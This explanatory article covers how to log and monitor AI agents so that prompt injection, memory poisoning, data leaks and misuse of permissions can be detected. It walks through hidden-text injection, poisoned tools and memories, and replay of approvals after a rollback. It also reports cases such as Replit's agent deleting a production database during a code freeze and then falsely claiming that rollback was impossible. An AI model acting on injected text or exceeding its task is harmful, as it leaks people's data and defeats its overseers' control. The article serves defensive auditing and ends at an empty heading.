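# Logging and monitoring AI systems to detect manipulation, data leaks and excess permissions

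## AI systems, their permissions, and what a log records

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, such as a search engine, mailbox, database or command line. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents by their capability to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". While a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer on a screen, an agent with access to a mail server can send the wrong document to the wrong person. Its owner then needs records good enough to establish what happened.

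In an invented example, a company has a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads mail from suppliers, looks up suppliers in a database and replies from the purchasing department's shared mailbox. Each morning a clerk types an instruction to deal with the new mail. Security agencies worry about systems much like this one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts.

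### How a tool call runs

The model in an agent only turns input into output. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that executes between one model call and the next. This code builds the prompt (the text that goes into the model), runs the tools, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes any memory that lasts from one run to another. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also determines which tools the model may call and when the run must stop.

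A tool call is one request by the model to use a tool, with the arguments it supplies. For the purchasing assistant the sequence goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the clerk's instruction, the company's standing instructions, and a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts.
2. The model returns a structured request, for instance the name of the mailbox tool and the argument "unread since yesterday".
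3. The harness takes out the arguments, applies whatever checks its programmers built in, and performs the operation with the assistant's credentials.
4. The harness adds the result, here the text of the new emails, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model returns another request or a final answer, and the loop continues until it stops requesting tools.

Permissions take effect at step 3, when the mail server or database checks which account made a request and accepts or refuses it on that basis. Neither system receives the conversation that led to the request. A sentence in the prompt such as "never send bank details outside the company" is text that the model may or may not follow, not a permission. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that accompany agents' workspaces, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the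 harness.

Some tools run outside the customer's systems. Anthropic, for example, performs web searches on its own servers, and the customer's harness receives only an account of what ran and what came back. The component that can make a first-hand record therefore varies by tool, which affects where an organisation should capture its records.

### Logs, traces and monitoring

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps, by choice or because the law requires it, so that someone can later establish who did what. Most software produces logs, but usually for the engineers who maintain it. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a common standard for such records, shows a typical line from a web server's log. The line contains a time, a process number, a request identifier and a note that the server had started to handle a request for its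 home page. According to the primer, lines like this usually lack context, such as where the call came from.

Engineers restore some of that context by grouping records. A span records a single operation, with a name, timing data and descriptive fields. A trace is the set of linked spans from one run. To link spans, each component passes identifying information to the next, which OpenTelemetry calls context propagation. Engineers can then assemble spans from different machines in the right order. One morning's work by the purchasing assistant would make one trace, with a span for each model call, mailbox read, database query and outgoing message.

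*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that spans record every input and output of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers. This includes the outside text the model received, its written reasoning, its actions and the output of any filters. In practice, logging methods often record less. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, found that they commonly retain inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer retain the model's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depended on earlier events, the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action.

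Monitoring means examining records during a run, or soon after it, to raise an alert or stop an action. An alert notifies a person or program that something in the records matches a condition marked as suspicious. Recording and monitoring use much the same data for different purposes. Records are kept as evidence and are most useful when complete, because an investigator may ask questions that nobody foresaw. Monitoring requires an immediate judgement based on the data that has arrived so far, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

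An organisation can have logging without monitoring, or monitoring without logging. Many complete logs go unread until something breaks. If the purchasing assistant sends out a confidential file at nine in the morning and somebody opens the log at noon, even a perfect log will help to measure the damage but will not prevent it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two research tools, AgentSpec and AGrail, that can block an agent's action while it runs but leave no lasting audit record. If such a tool wrongly lets an action through, investigators have no record from it to work from.

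### Manipulation, leaks and misuse of permissions

An agent has been manipulated when outside text, poisoned memory or an altered component steers it away from what its user asked for. The most common method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model will read and the model follows it as an instruction. The agent is vulnerable at step 4 of the loop, where the contents of an email enter the same conversation as the clerk's request. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data with no action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it.

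Injected instructions can stay in an agent's memory after a run ends. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. An attacker can also tamper with the components a company uses to build its agent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an innocuous-looking tool whose description, which the model reads to learn how the tool works, contains an instruction to send user data to a malicious party. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, lists poisoned components as one of the ten main risks of agents.

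A leak occurs when sensitive data reaches someone who is not entitled to it. A malfunctioning tool can cause a leak without an attacker, and the recipient may be a colleague. Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on both the content and the recipient. For example, the purchasing assistant might properly send a supplier's bank details to that supplier for confirmation, but sending them to a competing supplier would be a leak, even though the tool, mailbox and data are the same.

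Permission failures need finer distinctions, because people use "excessive permissions" for situations that leave quite different traces.

An agent is over-permissioned when it holds access rights that its task does not need, whether or not it uses them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A reviewer can find the problem before any harm occurs by comparing the agent's rights with what its task needs.

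An agent exceeds its permissions when it does something they do not currently cover. Systems that check every request should prevent this, but many do not check every request. The Directorate describes systems that check an agent's authority only at start-up and then rely on the stored result, which lets an attacker exploit a permission that should have expired. Stolen or leaked credentials have a similar effect. To detect unauthorized actions, a reviewer must know which permissions were in force when the agent acted.

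The hardest case is an agent using valid permissions for a purpose nobody approved. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, where a person with few permissions gets a program with many to act for them.

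An AI system can take unwelcome actions without malice. In August 2026 an AI assistant working for a customer of an Australian gym booked classes further ahead than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the removal achieved what the user wanted by a means the user had not explicitly approved, and that the agent could not undo it. A reviewer would need the user's request to recognize that the removal was unwelcome, because an access list would not show this.

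### What an ordinary log leaves out

Application logs developed for programs whose behaviour is fixed in code. If such a program deletes a file, an investigator can read the code and find the condition that triggered the deletion. An agent's next step depends on the text the model is given at the time, and the Directorate warns that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent deleting a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have induced it, and the system log will look the same in both cases.

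Agents often work through an employee's account, or through one that several people and programs share, which can make it hard to tell who acted. Booth and colleagues therefore want access systems to distinguish agent identities from human ones. In the Directorate's procurement scenario, the attacker changes contracts and payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

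The invented purchasing assistant can now go wrong. One of the morning's emails appears to concern delivery dates, but its sender has hidden a paragraph in white type on a white background. It contains an instruction to collect the bank details of all suppliers and mail them to an outside address for "verification". The clerk never sees it. The harness passes the full text to the model, the model requests a database query covering all 400 suppliers and then a message to the address, and the harness carries out both. The mail server's log gains one line:

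```text
2026-03-12T09:14:07Z mail01 id=4F2A91 from=purchasing@company.example to=records@outside.example size=61840 status=sent
```

Every field is accurate. A genuine reply to a supplier would produce a line of the same form, from the same mailbox, at the same time of day. The assistant has been manipulated and has leaked data. It was also over-permissioned, since answering mail about deliveries does not call for the bank details of every supplier. Yet it did not exceed its rights: the database allowed the query and the mail server allowed the message. An investigator who has only the log line cannot answer these questions:

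- Did a person send the message, or did the assistant? Both use the purchasing mailbox.
- What had the clerk asked for that morning?
- Which text prompted the message, and who wrote that text?
- What did the 61,840 bytes contain, and which records did they come from?
- Was the recipient entitled to any of it?
- Which rights did the assistant hold at 09:14, and who had granted them?
- Did anyone approve the message, or did a filter block an earlier attempt that the assistant then reworded?
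- Did the hidden instruction also enter the assistant's memory, where it could act again tomorrow?
- Has anybody edited the line since?

The database may have its own log, with a query from the assistant's account a minute earlier. That would help, but without a shared trace identifier the investigator can only guess from the times that the query and the message belong together. The query log may also record too little. Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that appears in a log and one that an investigator can reconstruct from it. If an entry notes a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, the action appears in the log but an investigator can't reconstruct it.

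They also show that a missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires a person to approve any mail before it goes to a new outside address. Checking the log against that rule can show that the assistant complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to decide. The line above has too little information because mail logs of this kind have no field for approvals, and keeping more lines of the same form would not help.

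## Recording who acted and with what authority

An investigator needs other facts besides an approval to judge whether the 09:14 message was within the assistant's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists what the record of each tool call should contain.

### The fields of an authority record

The record should include the instruction and a stable identifier, such as a staff number, for the person who gave it. Agent software often lacks this information. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw, a harness that connects agents to chat channels and tools, and three related harnesses. All four check the sender mainly to decide whether to let a message in, and only IronClaw keeps a stable user identifier after that. SecLawAI attaches a chat number and the sender's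 unverified first name. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a single trusted operator, so omitting a stable identifier is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a company with forty clerks could not tell from such a record which of them gave the instruction.

Each agent needs its own identity, and the record should name its owner and the account it used. If the agent received the work from another agent, the record should also include the delegation chain, which shows how authority passed from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Information can be lost at each handover. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it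 makes the payment.

When authority passes through a chain of agents, the last credential looks normal, so a reviewer needs to see the scope of authority at every handover, as it stood at the time of the call. Rights should stay the same or shrink along the chain, and a handover where they grow deserves attention. Some proposed systems have each agent sign its handover cryptographically. A signature shows that the holder of a key delegated the authority, but not that the person who started the chain intended the final action, such as a payment.

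Permissions change, so the record of each action should include those in effect at the time. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) asks for the permissions actually in effect, the tools available, the token's limits and any time restriction. Goli points out that a policy of minimal access does not prove that an agent had minimal access when an incident occurred. Yet Wang and colleagues found that logs seldom retain permissions.

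The policy decision is whether the access software allowed or denied the request, along with the rule it applied and the version of the rules. Refusals belong in the log too. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads an invitation asking it to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The user had asked only for a summary of the week's meetings, so the access software refuses both the salary lookup and the email, and stores the rule and the outcome. No data has left, and the company can see the attempt in the log.

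An approval is a person's agreement to a specific action. Its log entry should record who gave it and when, what they agreed to, when it expires, how many times the agent may use it, and how many times the agent has used it.

For the purchasing assistant, suppose that the clerk can open bank details for one supplier at a time, and that company rules require approval before mail goes to a new outside address. The database query and the message would leave this authority record:

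| Field | Database query, 09:13 | Outgoing message, 09:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Clerk 1182, at 08:55: "deal with the new mail" | Same |
| Agent | Purchasing assistant, run 0312-1; owner: head of purchasing | Same |
| Account used | Assistant's own database account | Shared purchasing mailbox |
| Delegation chain | Clerk 1182 to purchasing assistant | Same |
| Agent's rights at that time | Read all supplier fields, any number of suppliers; IT granted this on 3 November 2025 | Send to any address; IT granted this on 3 November 2025 |
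| Clerk's rights at that time | Read bank details, one supplier per query | Send to any address |
| Approved task | Answer suppliers' new mail | Same |
| Policy decision | Allow: rule 7, version 12 | Allow: rule 3, version 12 |
| Approval | Not required | Required for a new address; none given; uses: 0 |

An investigator can now establish that the assistant sent the message and that nobody approved it. The access software allowed the message because the company had never added its rule about new addresses.

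### Borrowed and shared accounts

If the purchasing assistant logged in to the database as clerk 1182, the database log would record the assistant's queries as the clerk's. The company could not tell the two apart, so it could not work out which rights the assistant needs. It also could not suspend the assistant without locking out the clerk.

If three people and five programs share one mailbox password, the log shows only that one of the eight acted, so nobody can compare the action with that user's permissions. If someone steals the password, the company must replace it for all eight, including the programs that nobody remembers setting up.

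Even when an agent has its own account, the log may not identify the person it acted for. Surapani and colleagues report that in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, every call traces back to the agent's service account but does not identify that person. They find the same omission in tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, when these use OAuth. Under OAuth, a service issues a program an access token, a digital pass with limited rights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, suggests that the omission arises because OAuth and similar standards assume a single identified party, human or machine, behind each request. An agent's request has at least two parties behind it, so the log needs a field for each.

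Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments. Some of the rest may be able to do so in their most important systems, but not in all of them.

### Finding rights that an agent does not use

A reviewer finds an agent's excess permissions by listing all the permissions it holds and removing those it used during a chosen period. A log of actions is not enough on its own, because it shows only the permissions the agent used.

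Suppose the purchasing assistant holds 60 rights, where one right means one kind of operation on one kind of data, such as reading supplier addresses. Over 90 days, the log shows that it used 9 of them:

60 granted − 9 used = 51 to review

If an assistant is granted 60 rights and uses only 9 of them, 51 rights, or 85%, go unused. To make this comparison, the reviewer needs the list of rights granted and the list of rights used to be in the same terms. If an administrator put the assistant in a "purchasing" group, the reviewer must first expand the group into individual rights. If one of the 9 rights used is not on the list of rights granted, 52 granted rights went unused, and the reviewer has found either a violation or an outdated list.

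Automatically removing all 51 rights would be a mistake. Most may have come with a standard role and be unnecessary. But the assistant might archive supplier contracts every June, which a 90-day period ending in March would not cover. It may also hold a right to freeze payments to a supplier after a fraud report, which it has never used but the company will one day need. A right granted last week has hardly had time to be used. A 13-month period would cover the yearly tasks, but the emergency right would still look unnecessary, and rights that really are unnecessary would remain for over a year. It is better to ask the assistant's owner about the 51 rights, since the owner can remove each one, keep it, or replace it with a temporary grant.

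The subtraction can also make a dangerous right look necessary. The hidden email caused the assistant to read the bank details of 400 suppliers, so "read bank details" now counts as one of the 9 rights used. Even legitimate use can hide excess access, for example if the assistant needs three suppliers' details a day but can read all of them. Reviewers therefore also need to look at how the assistant used those 9 rights.

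An alternative is to grant each right only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising for riskier systems but notes that it makes agents less convenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. Companies that give agents permanent rights should at least repeat the review when an agent gains a tool or a tool changes. Surapani and colleagues note that either event can extend what the agent can do without any change to its code.

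### Checking each call

A reviewer or program finds violations by comparing each call with the agent's permissions, the permissions of the person who made the request, and the task that person approved.

The assistant's own permissions allowed its query at 09:13, but the clerk's did not, because the clerk can open only one supplier's bank details at a time. A check against the clerk's permissions would have caught the query. The message at 09:14 passes a check against either set of permissions, because the clerk may write to anyone. The problem with it can be found only by comparing it with the task, which was to answer suppliers' mail.

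Comparing tool calls with the user's rights is routine for software if the necessary fields exist, but Siu and colleagues found nothing in the four harnesses that related the two.

Comparing a call with a task is much harder, because permissions describe tools rather than the purpose of a task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a permission that allows an agent to call a transfer function but cannot specify "transfer $100 to Bob". A newer standard can include details such as the amount and recipient, but the agent then needs a separate permission for every call, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step.

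The user's instruction may not contain the values that software checks. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday". The agent is authorized to spend up to $1,500 and pays $847. Software can easily check that $847 is below the limit, but the user never mentioned a limit, so somebody had to supply it. The payment service cannot check whether $847 was the cheapest fare because it does not have the search results.

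In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond their task when access controls allow it. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and listed in advance the actions that each instruction did not cover. Across four models and three harnesses, agents took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, the user asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace, and the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

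The tasks derive from known failures, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday office work. The comparison between matched pairs of tasks is more informative, with agents overstepping in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious injections. A company that checks the task only when it suspects an attack would miss much of this overstepping.

Zhang and colleagues had another model judge the finished runs, and it agreed with a human on 97 of a sample of 100. This is encouraging, but the judge had a written list of forbidden actions for each task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers tested access tokens limited to one task, and they also wrote out the permitted actions by hand instead of inferring them from the instruction. Both studies relied on lists that nobody writes for an instruction like "deal with the new mail".

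A log can record unclear cases as unclear. The test system in *MasDrift* (2026), which covers agents that delegate to each other, uses a separate model to compare a call's content, operation and recipient with the authorized scope. The result is a match, a mismatch or "uncertain", and the system also counts a failure of the checking model as uncertain. After a match, the system checks whether the rule allows the call immediately, requires the user's approval first, or forbids it. A company that logged these results could count the calls its checks had been unable to classify.

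The model that runs the agent should not make the final decision on whether an action is authorized. Siu and colleagues gave ten models from spring 2026 pairs of scenarios that differed in a single fact about authority, such as whether a document's author was a verified colleague, so that the model should act in one and refuse in the other. Even with the relevant facts in the prompt, the models got both right in only 49% of pairs. They also failed to complete 37% of authorized requests. Software that blocked every unauthorized call would have raised the share of pairs they got right from 49% to only 63%, because it cannot make a model carry out an authorized request.

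### One approval, several actions

Many harnesses save the agent's state at intervals so that they can restore an earlier state after a crash or a mistake and try again. Restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done in other systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores the state from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. A bank can normally recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

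In the researchers' tests with simulated services, all ten restored runs produced duplicates, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore. The tests covered only one model in one harness, but the researchers also found reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks, such as tools running twice after a single approval.

The same method can restore a used approval. In a second scenario, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when its state contained the token but no sign of any deletion, and tells it to delete Bob's data. Both attempts at reuse succeeded when the receiving service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens.

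The approval log shows one approval, for Alice, but the execution log shows two deletions. Zheng and colleagues note that the discrepancy appears only when someone compares the two logs. To allow this comparison, each approval needs an identifier, and the log entry for every action taken under it should record that identifier and the action's target. A reviewer can then spot violations such as two completed actions under a single-use approval, or an action on Bob under an approval for Alice. The log must also record the outcome of each attempt, because a retry after a genuine failure is legitimate. The number of times an approval has been used must be stored outside the agent's saved state, or a rollback will reset it.

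An expiry time is of limited help because a token can still be valid after the task is finished. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, so an approval does not prove that the approver was paying attention. It therefore helps to keep the text that the approver saw.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, and held access tokens for those accounts. Intruders stole the tokens and used them against more than 700 organisations between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to SC Media. The intruders were acting under the chatbot's identity, and the chatbot itself did not malfunction.

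One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline from its investigation, with times in UTC:

- On 12 August at 22:14:08, someone logged in with the Drift integration's credential. A second later they requested a list of every type of data in the account.
- On 14 August they counted the accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the limits on how much data they could request.
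- On 17 August at 11:11:23 they logged in from a new network address. Between 11:11:56 and 11:15:18 they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases. At 11:15:42 they deleted the export job.

Salesforce accepted these requests because the credential was valid. It could not check them against a user's rights, because no user had asked for anything. The task offered the best chance of detection, because a website chatbot has no obvious reason to count every account. The network addresses and client program names also revealed the intruders. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its investigation, listed several of each so that other customers could search for them. If every genuine Drift request had carried the identifier of a visitor's chat, the intruders would have had to forge one.

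Cloudflare writes that the intruders "concealed the primary evidence" by deleting the job, but that its staff reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also report that the intruders deleted query jobs but that "logs were not impacted". The stolen credential could delete the job but evidently not the event logs.

The logs survived, but Cloudflare began its response only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which its customers had pasted into support cases. Salesforce customers also depended on Salesforce for some of the detail, and Larsen and colleagues advised them to open a support case to obtain the intruders' exact queries.

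Customers could not tell from their logs how the tokens were stolen, because the theft happened at Salesloft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into either.

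### Replit: a valid right and an instruction not to use it

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. On 18 July he wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit had deleted "our entire database" during the freeze. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database and called this "unacceptable".

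The agent had the access it needed and was working for Lemkin, the database's owner, so checks against the rights of either would have passed. It violated a freeze that was written as an instruction in the conversation, not set as a permission. An authority record would have needed a separate entry for the freeze, with its start time and the name of the person who declared it. Software could then have refused any later change without interpreting the task.

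The agent's own explanations were poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated them after the event. In replies that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

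A rollback that repairs data can also damage the record. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback also resets the "AI conversation context". If Lemkin's instruction to freeze existed only in that conversation, restoring the database could have removed the evidence of it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases removes the permission of an agent working on development to change live data, so an ordinary access check can stop it even if it ignores the instruction.

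## Recording what the system read, to detect manipulation

An investigator can't tell from the authority record why the purchasing assistant chose the address for its 09:14 message. To find out, the investigator needs the text that the model had read by then.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three tool calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account number that the transaction lookup returned. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an injected request for payment, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. A log of tool names would be identical for both runs, and adding the account number would not show where the agent had found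 it.

The provenance of a piece of content is its recorded origin and how far the organisation trusts that origin. Kekatos and colleagues tested a provenance rule on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test set for prompt injection. A rule that flagged all payments caught 79.2% of successful banking attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. When they changed it to flag only payments to payees missing from earlier account data, it caught 70% of attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% represents five fewer false alarms.

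### Eight points where content moves

Shah and Kathrotia list eight operations in which the harness moves content from one place to another, which they call transfers. They want the harness to write a record at each one, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Most of these records need four facts about the content:

- its source, such as an email or a database
- a trust label, which the harness assigns according to the source
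- a fingerprint (or hash), a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does
- its lineage, meaning links to the earlier pieces of content from which it was made

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page, file or email | The model follows instructions in it | Source, trust label, fingerprint, the tool call that fetched it |
| Assembling the prompt | The harness loads an altered rule file or a poisoned memory | Fingerprints of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories |
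| Shortening the history | The summary omits a user's constraint | Constraints before and after, link to the full history |
| Writing memory | The agent saves an outsider's instruction | Source, trust label, lineage, who or what wrote it |
| Merging memories | A claim loses its source label | Lineage, trust label, entries replaced |
| Acting | The agent acts on untrusted content | Arguments, their lineage, approval, time |
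| Rolling back | Part of the deleted state survives | Identifiers of every restored part |
| Delegating | Another agent receives untrusted content without its label | Task, content and labels passed on, result returned |

### Reading and assembling the prompt

The harness should assign the trust label when a tool returns its result, and should ignore any statements in the text about its origin, because an attacker can forge them. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that treated a payee as known if it had appeared earlier in a field formatted like an account or directory entry. To each run the rule had flagged, they added one line in that format naming the attacker's account. The rule then accepted the payee in 94% of 403 banking runs, and a similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

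They closed this gap by accepting a payee only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule. On runs without planted lines, the original and repaired rules gave identical results, so a company that tests only on ordinary traffic would not discover the weakness.

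The company needs a copy of the text as the model received it, as well as the fingerprint. A fingerprint can prove that a stored copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it, and web pages change and people delete emails. For the purchasing assistant, the copy must include the white text that the clerk couldn't see. For agents that operate a screen, the company should keep the screenshot, since the harness cannot fetch it again.

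Lineage becomes less precise once content passes through the model. The harness can record which pieces of text were in the prompt, but not which of them led the model to act. If an address in a tool call occurs in only one of those pieces, the link to that piece is strong. If the model wrote a tool-call argument in its own words, the record only narrows the possible sources to the text in the prompt.

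### Shortening the history

Models accept a limited amount of text at once. When a run gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw agents had deleted her entire inbox. She had asked for suggestions and said not to act until instructed. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue explained that her real inbox, unlike a small test inbox, was big enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

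*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of a similar task with one model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the constraint. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A record showing that a constraint survived compaction therefore does not prove that the agent obeyed it.

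In their wider tests, summaries preserved an average of 17% of users' constraints. Many of the long histories in these tests were assembled from unrelated conversations, which may have made a constraint easier to lose. But even in real coding histories, no method preserved more than 28.6%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can often reread a specification from a file, but a passing "ask me first" may exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that an attacker can also cause this loss deliberately.

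The harness should therefore list the user's constraints before and after each compaction and keep a link to the full history. Software can compare file names and other identifiers exactly, but a model has to judge whether a paraphrase still contains a constraint. In their three controlled scenarios, Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of constraints by extracting them separately and attaching them to the summary. Shah and Kathrotia advise extracting constraints from the user's messages before any outside text enters the prompt, so that injected text can't change the list.

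Summaries also complicate trust labels. If a summary of forty messages gets the lowest trust label among them, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted. If it gets a higher label, text from the web page is treated as trusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

### Writing and merging memory

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, measured how often injected instructions survive in an agent's memory. They gave agents harmless-looking documents containing such instructions, then started new sessions in a simulated office. On average, OpenClaw saved the instruction in 73.7% of trials and leaked private data in 55.5% of the later-session trials. For Claude Code, a coding agent, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results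 don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's models. The agents usually answered the user's original question correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

Companies already try to influence assistants' memories for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and notes that their success varied between assistants.

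A purchasing assistant with a poisoned memory might recommend one supplier for months without making a forbidden tool call. A simple trust label might not help either, because the text that poisoned the memory arrives as though the user had typed it. The record would need to show that a link had filled in the request. Microsoft suggests searching logs of emails and clicks for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember".

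Even honest content can gain too much authority when a harness condenses conversations into memories. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The user lives in Seattle". An agent may update the user's profile if the user said this, but not if it came from a third party's report. The researchers tested 49 combinations of memory method and model, and in 48 of them some memories lost this distinction. The remaining combination saved none of the unauthorized claims.

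When memories had no source labels, agents took the requested action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not authorize it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they evidently weren't distinguishing between the two. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced unauthorized actions only to 40.5%, but a separate label reduced them to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, automatically assigned labels cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero in 350 cases. With or without labels, agents completed only about 40% of the authorized tasks, because the memory often omitted the necessary fact.

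### Acting, rolling back and delegating

Each action's record needs to show what authorized the action and where each of its arguments came from. A reviewer can then find payments to an account number that came from an email, even if every permission was valid.

After a rollback, deleted text can still affect a model through stored data that ordinary logs don't cover. The server running the model may keep intermediate results from processing text, called the KV cache, to save time on the next request. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected part of a conversation but the server keeps the cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent sent a sensitive file to an attacker's address, even though the request didn't contain the attacker's text. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation prevented all 25.

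The 63 cases covered seven families of downloadable models. Two families failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. The fault occurs only when a session reuses its own saved cache, and a common type of cache that matches only text present in the request is not affected. Where the fault occurs, even a perfect copy of the request would show no sign of it. The rollback record should therefore identify the cache along with the restored files, history and memory, or state that the model's provider hides the cache.

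When agents delegate tasks, text from a malicious page can reach agents that never opened it. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes how this happens through summaries, extracted data and delegated subtasks. If the first agent passes on a summary without its trust label, the second agent's log will show only a request from a colleague's agent. Agents therefore have to include the labels and lineage both when they delegate a task and when they return the result.

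### From a web page to a prohibited action

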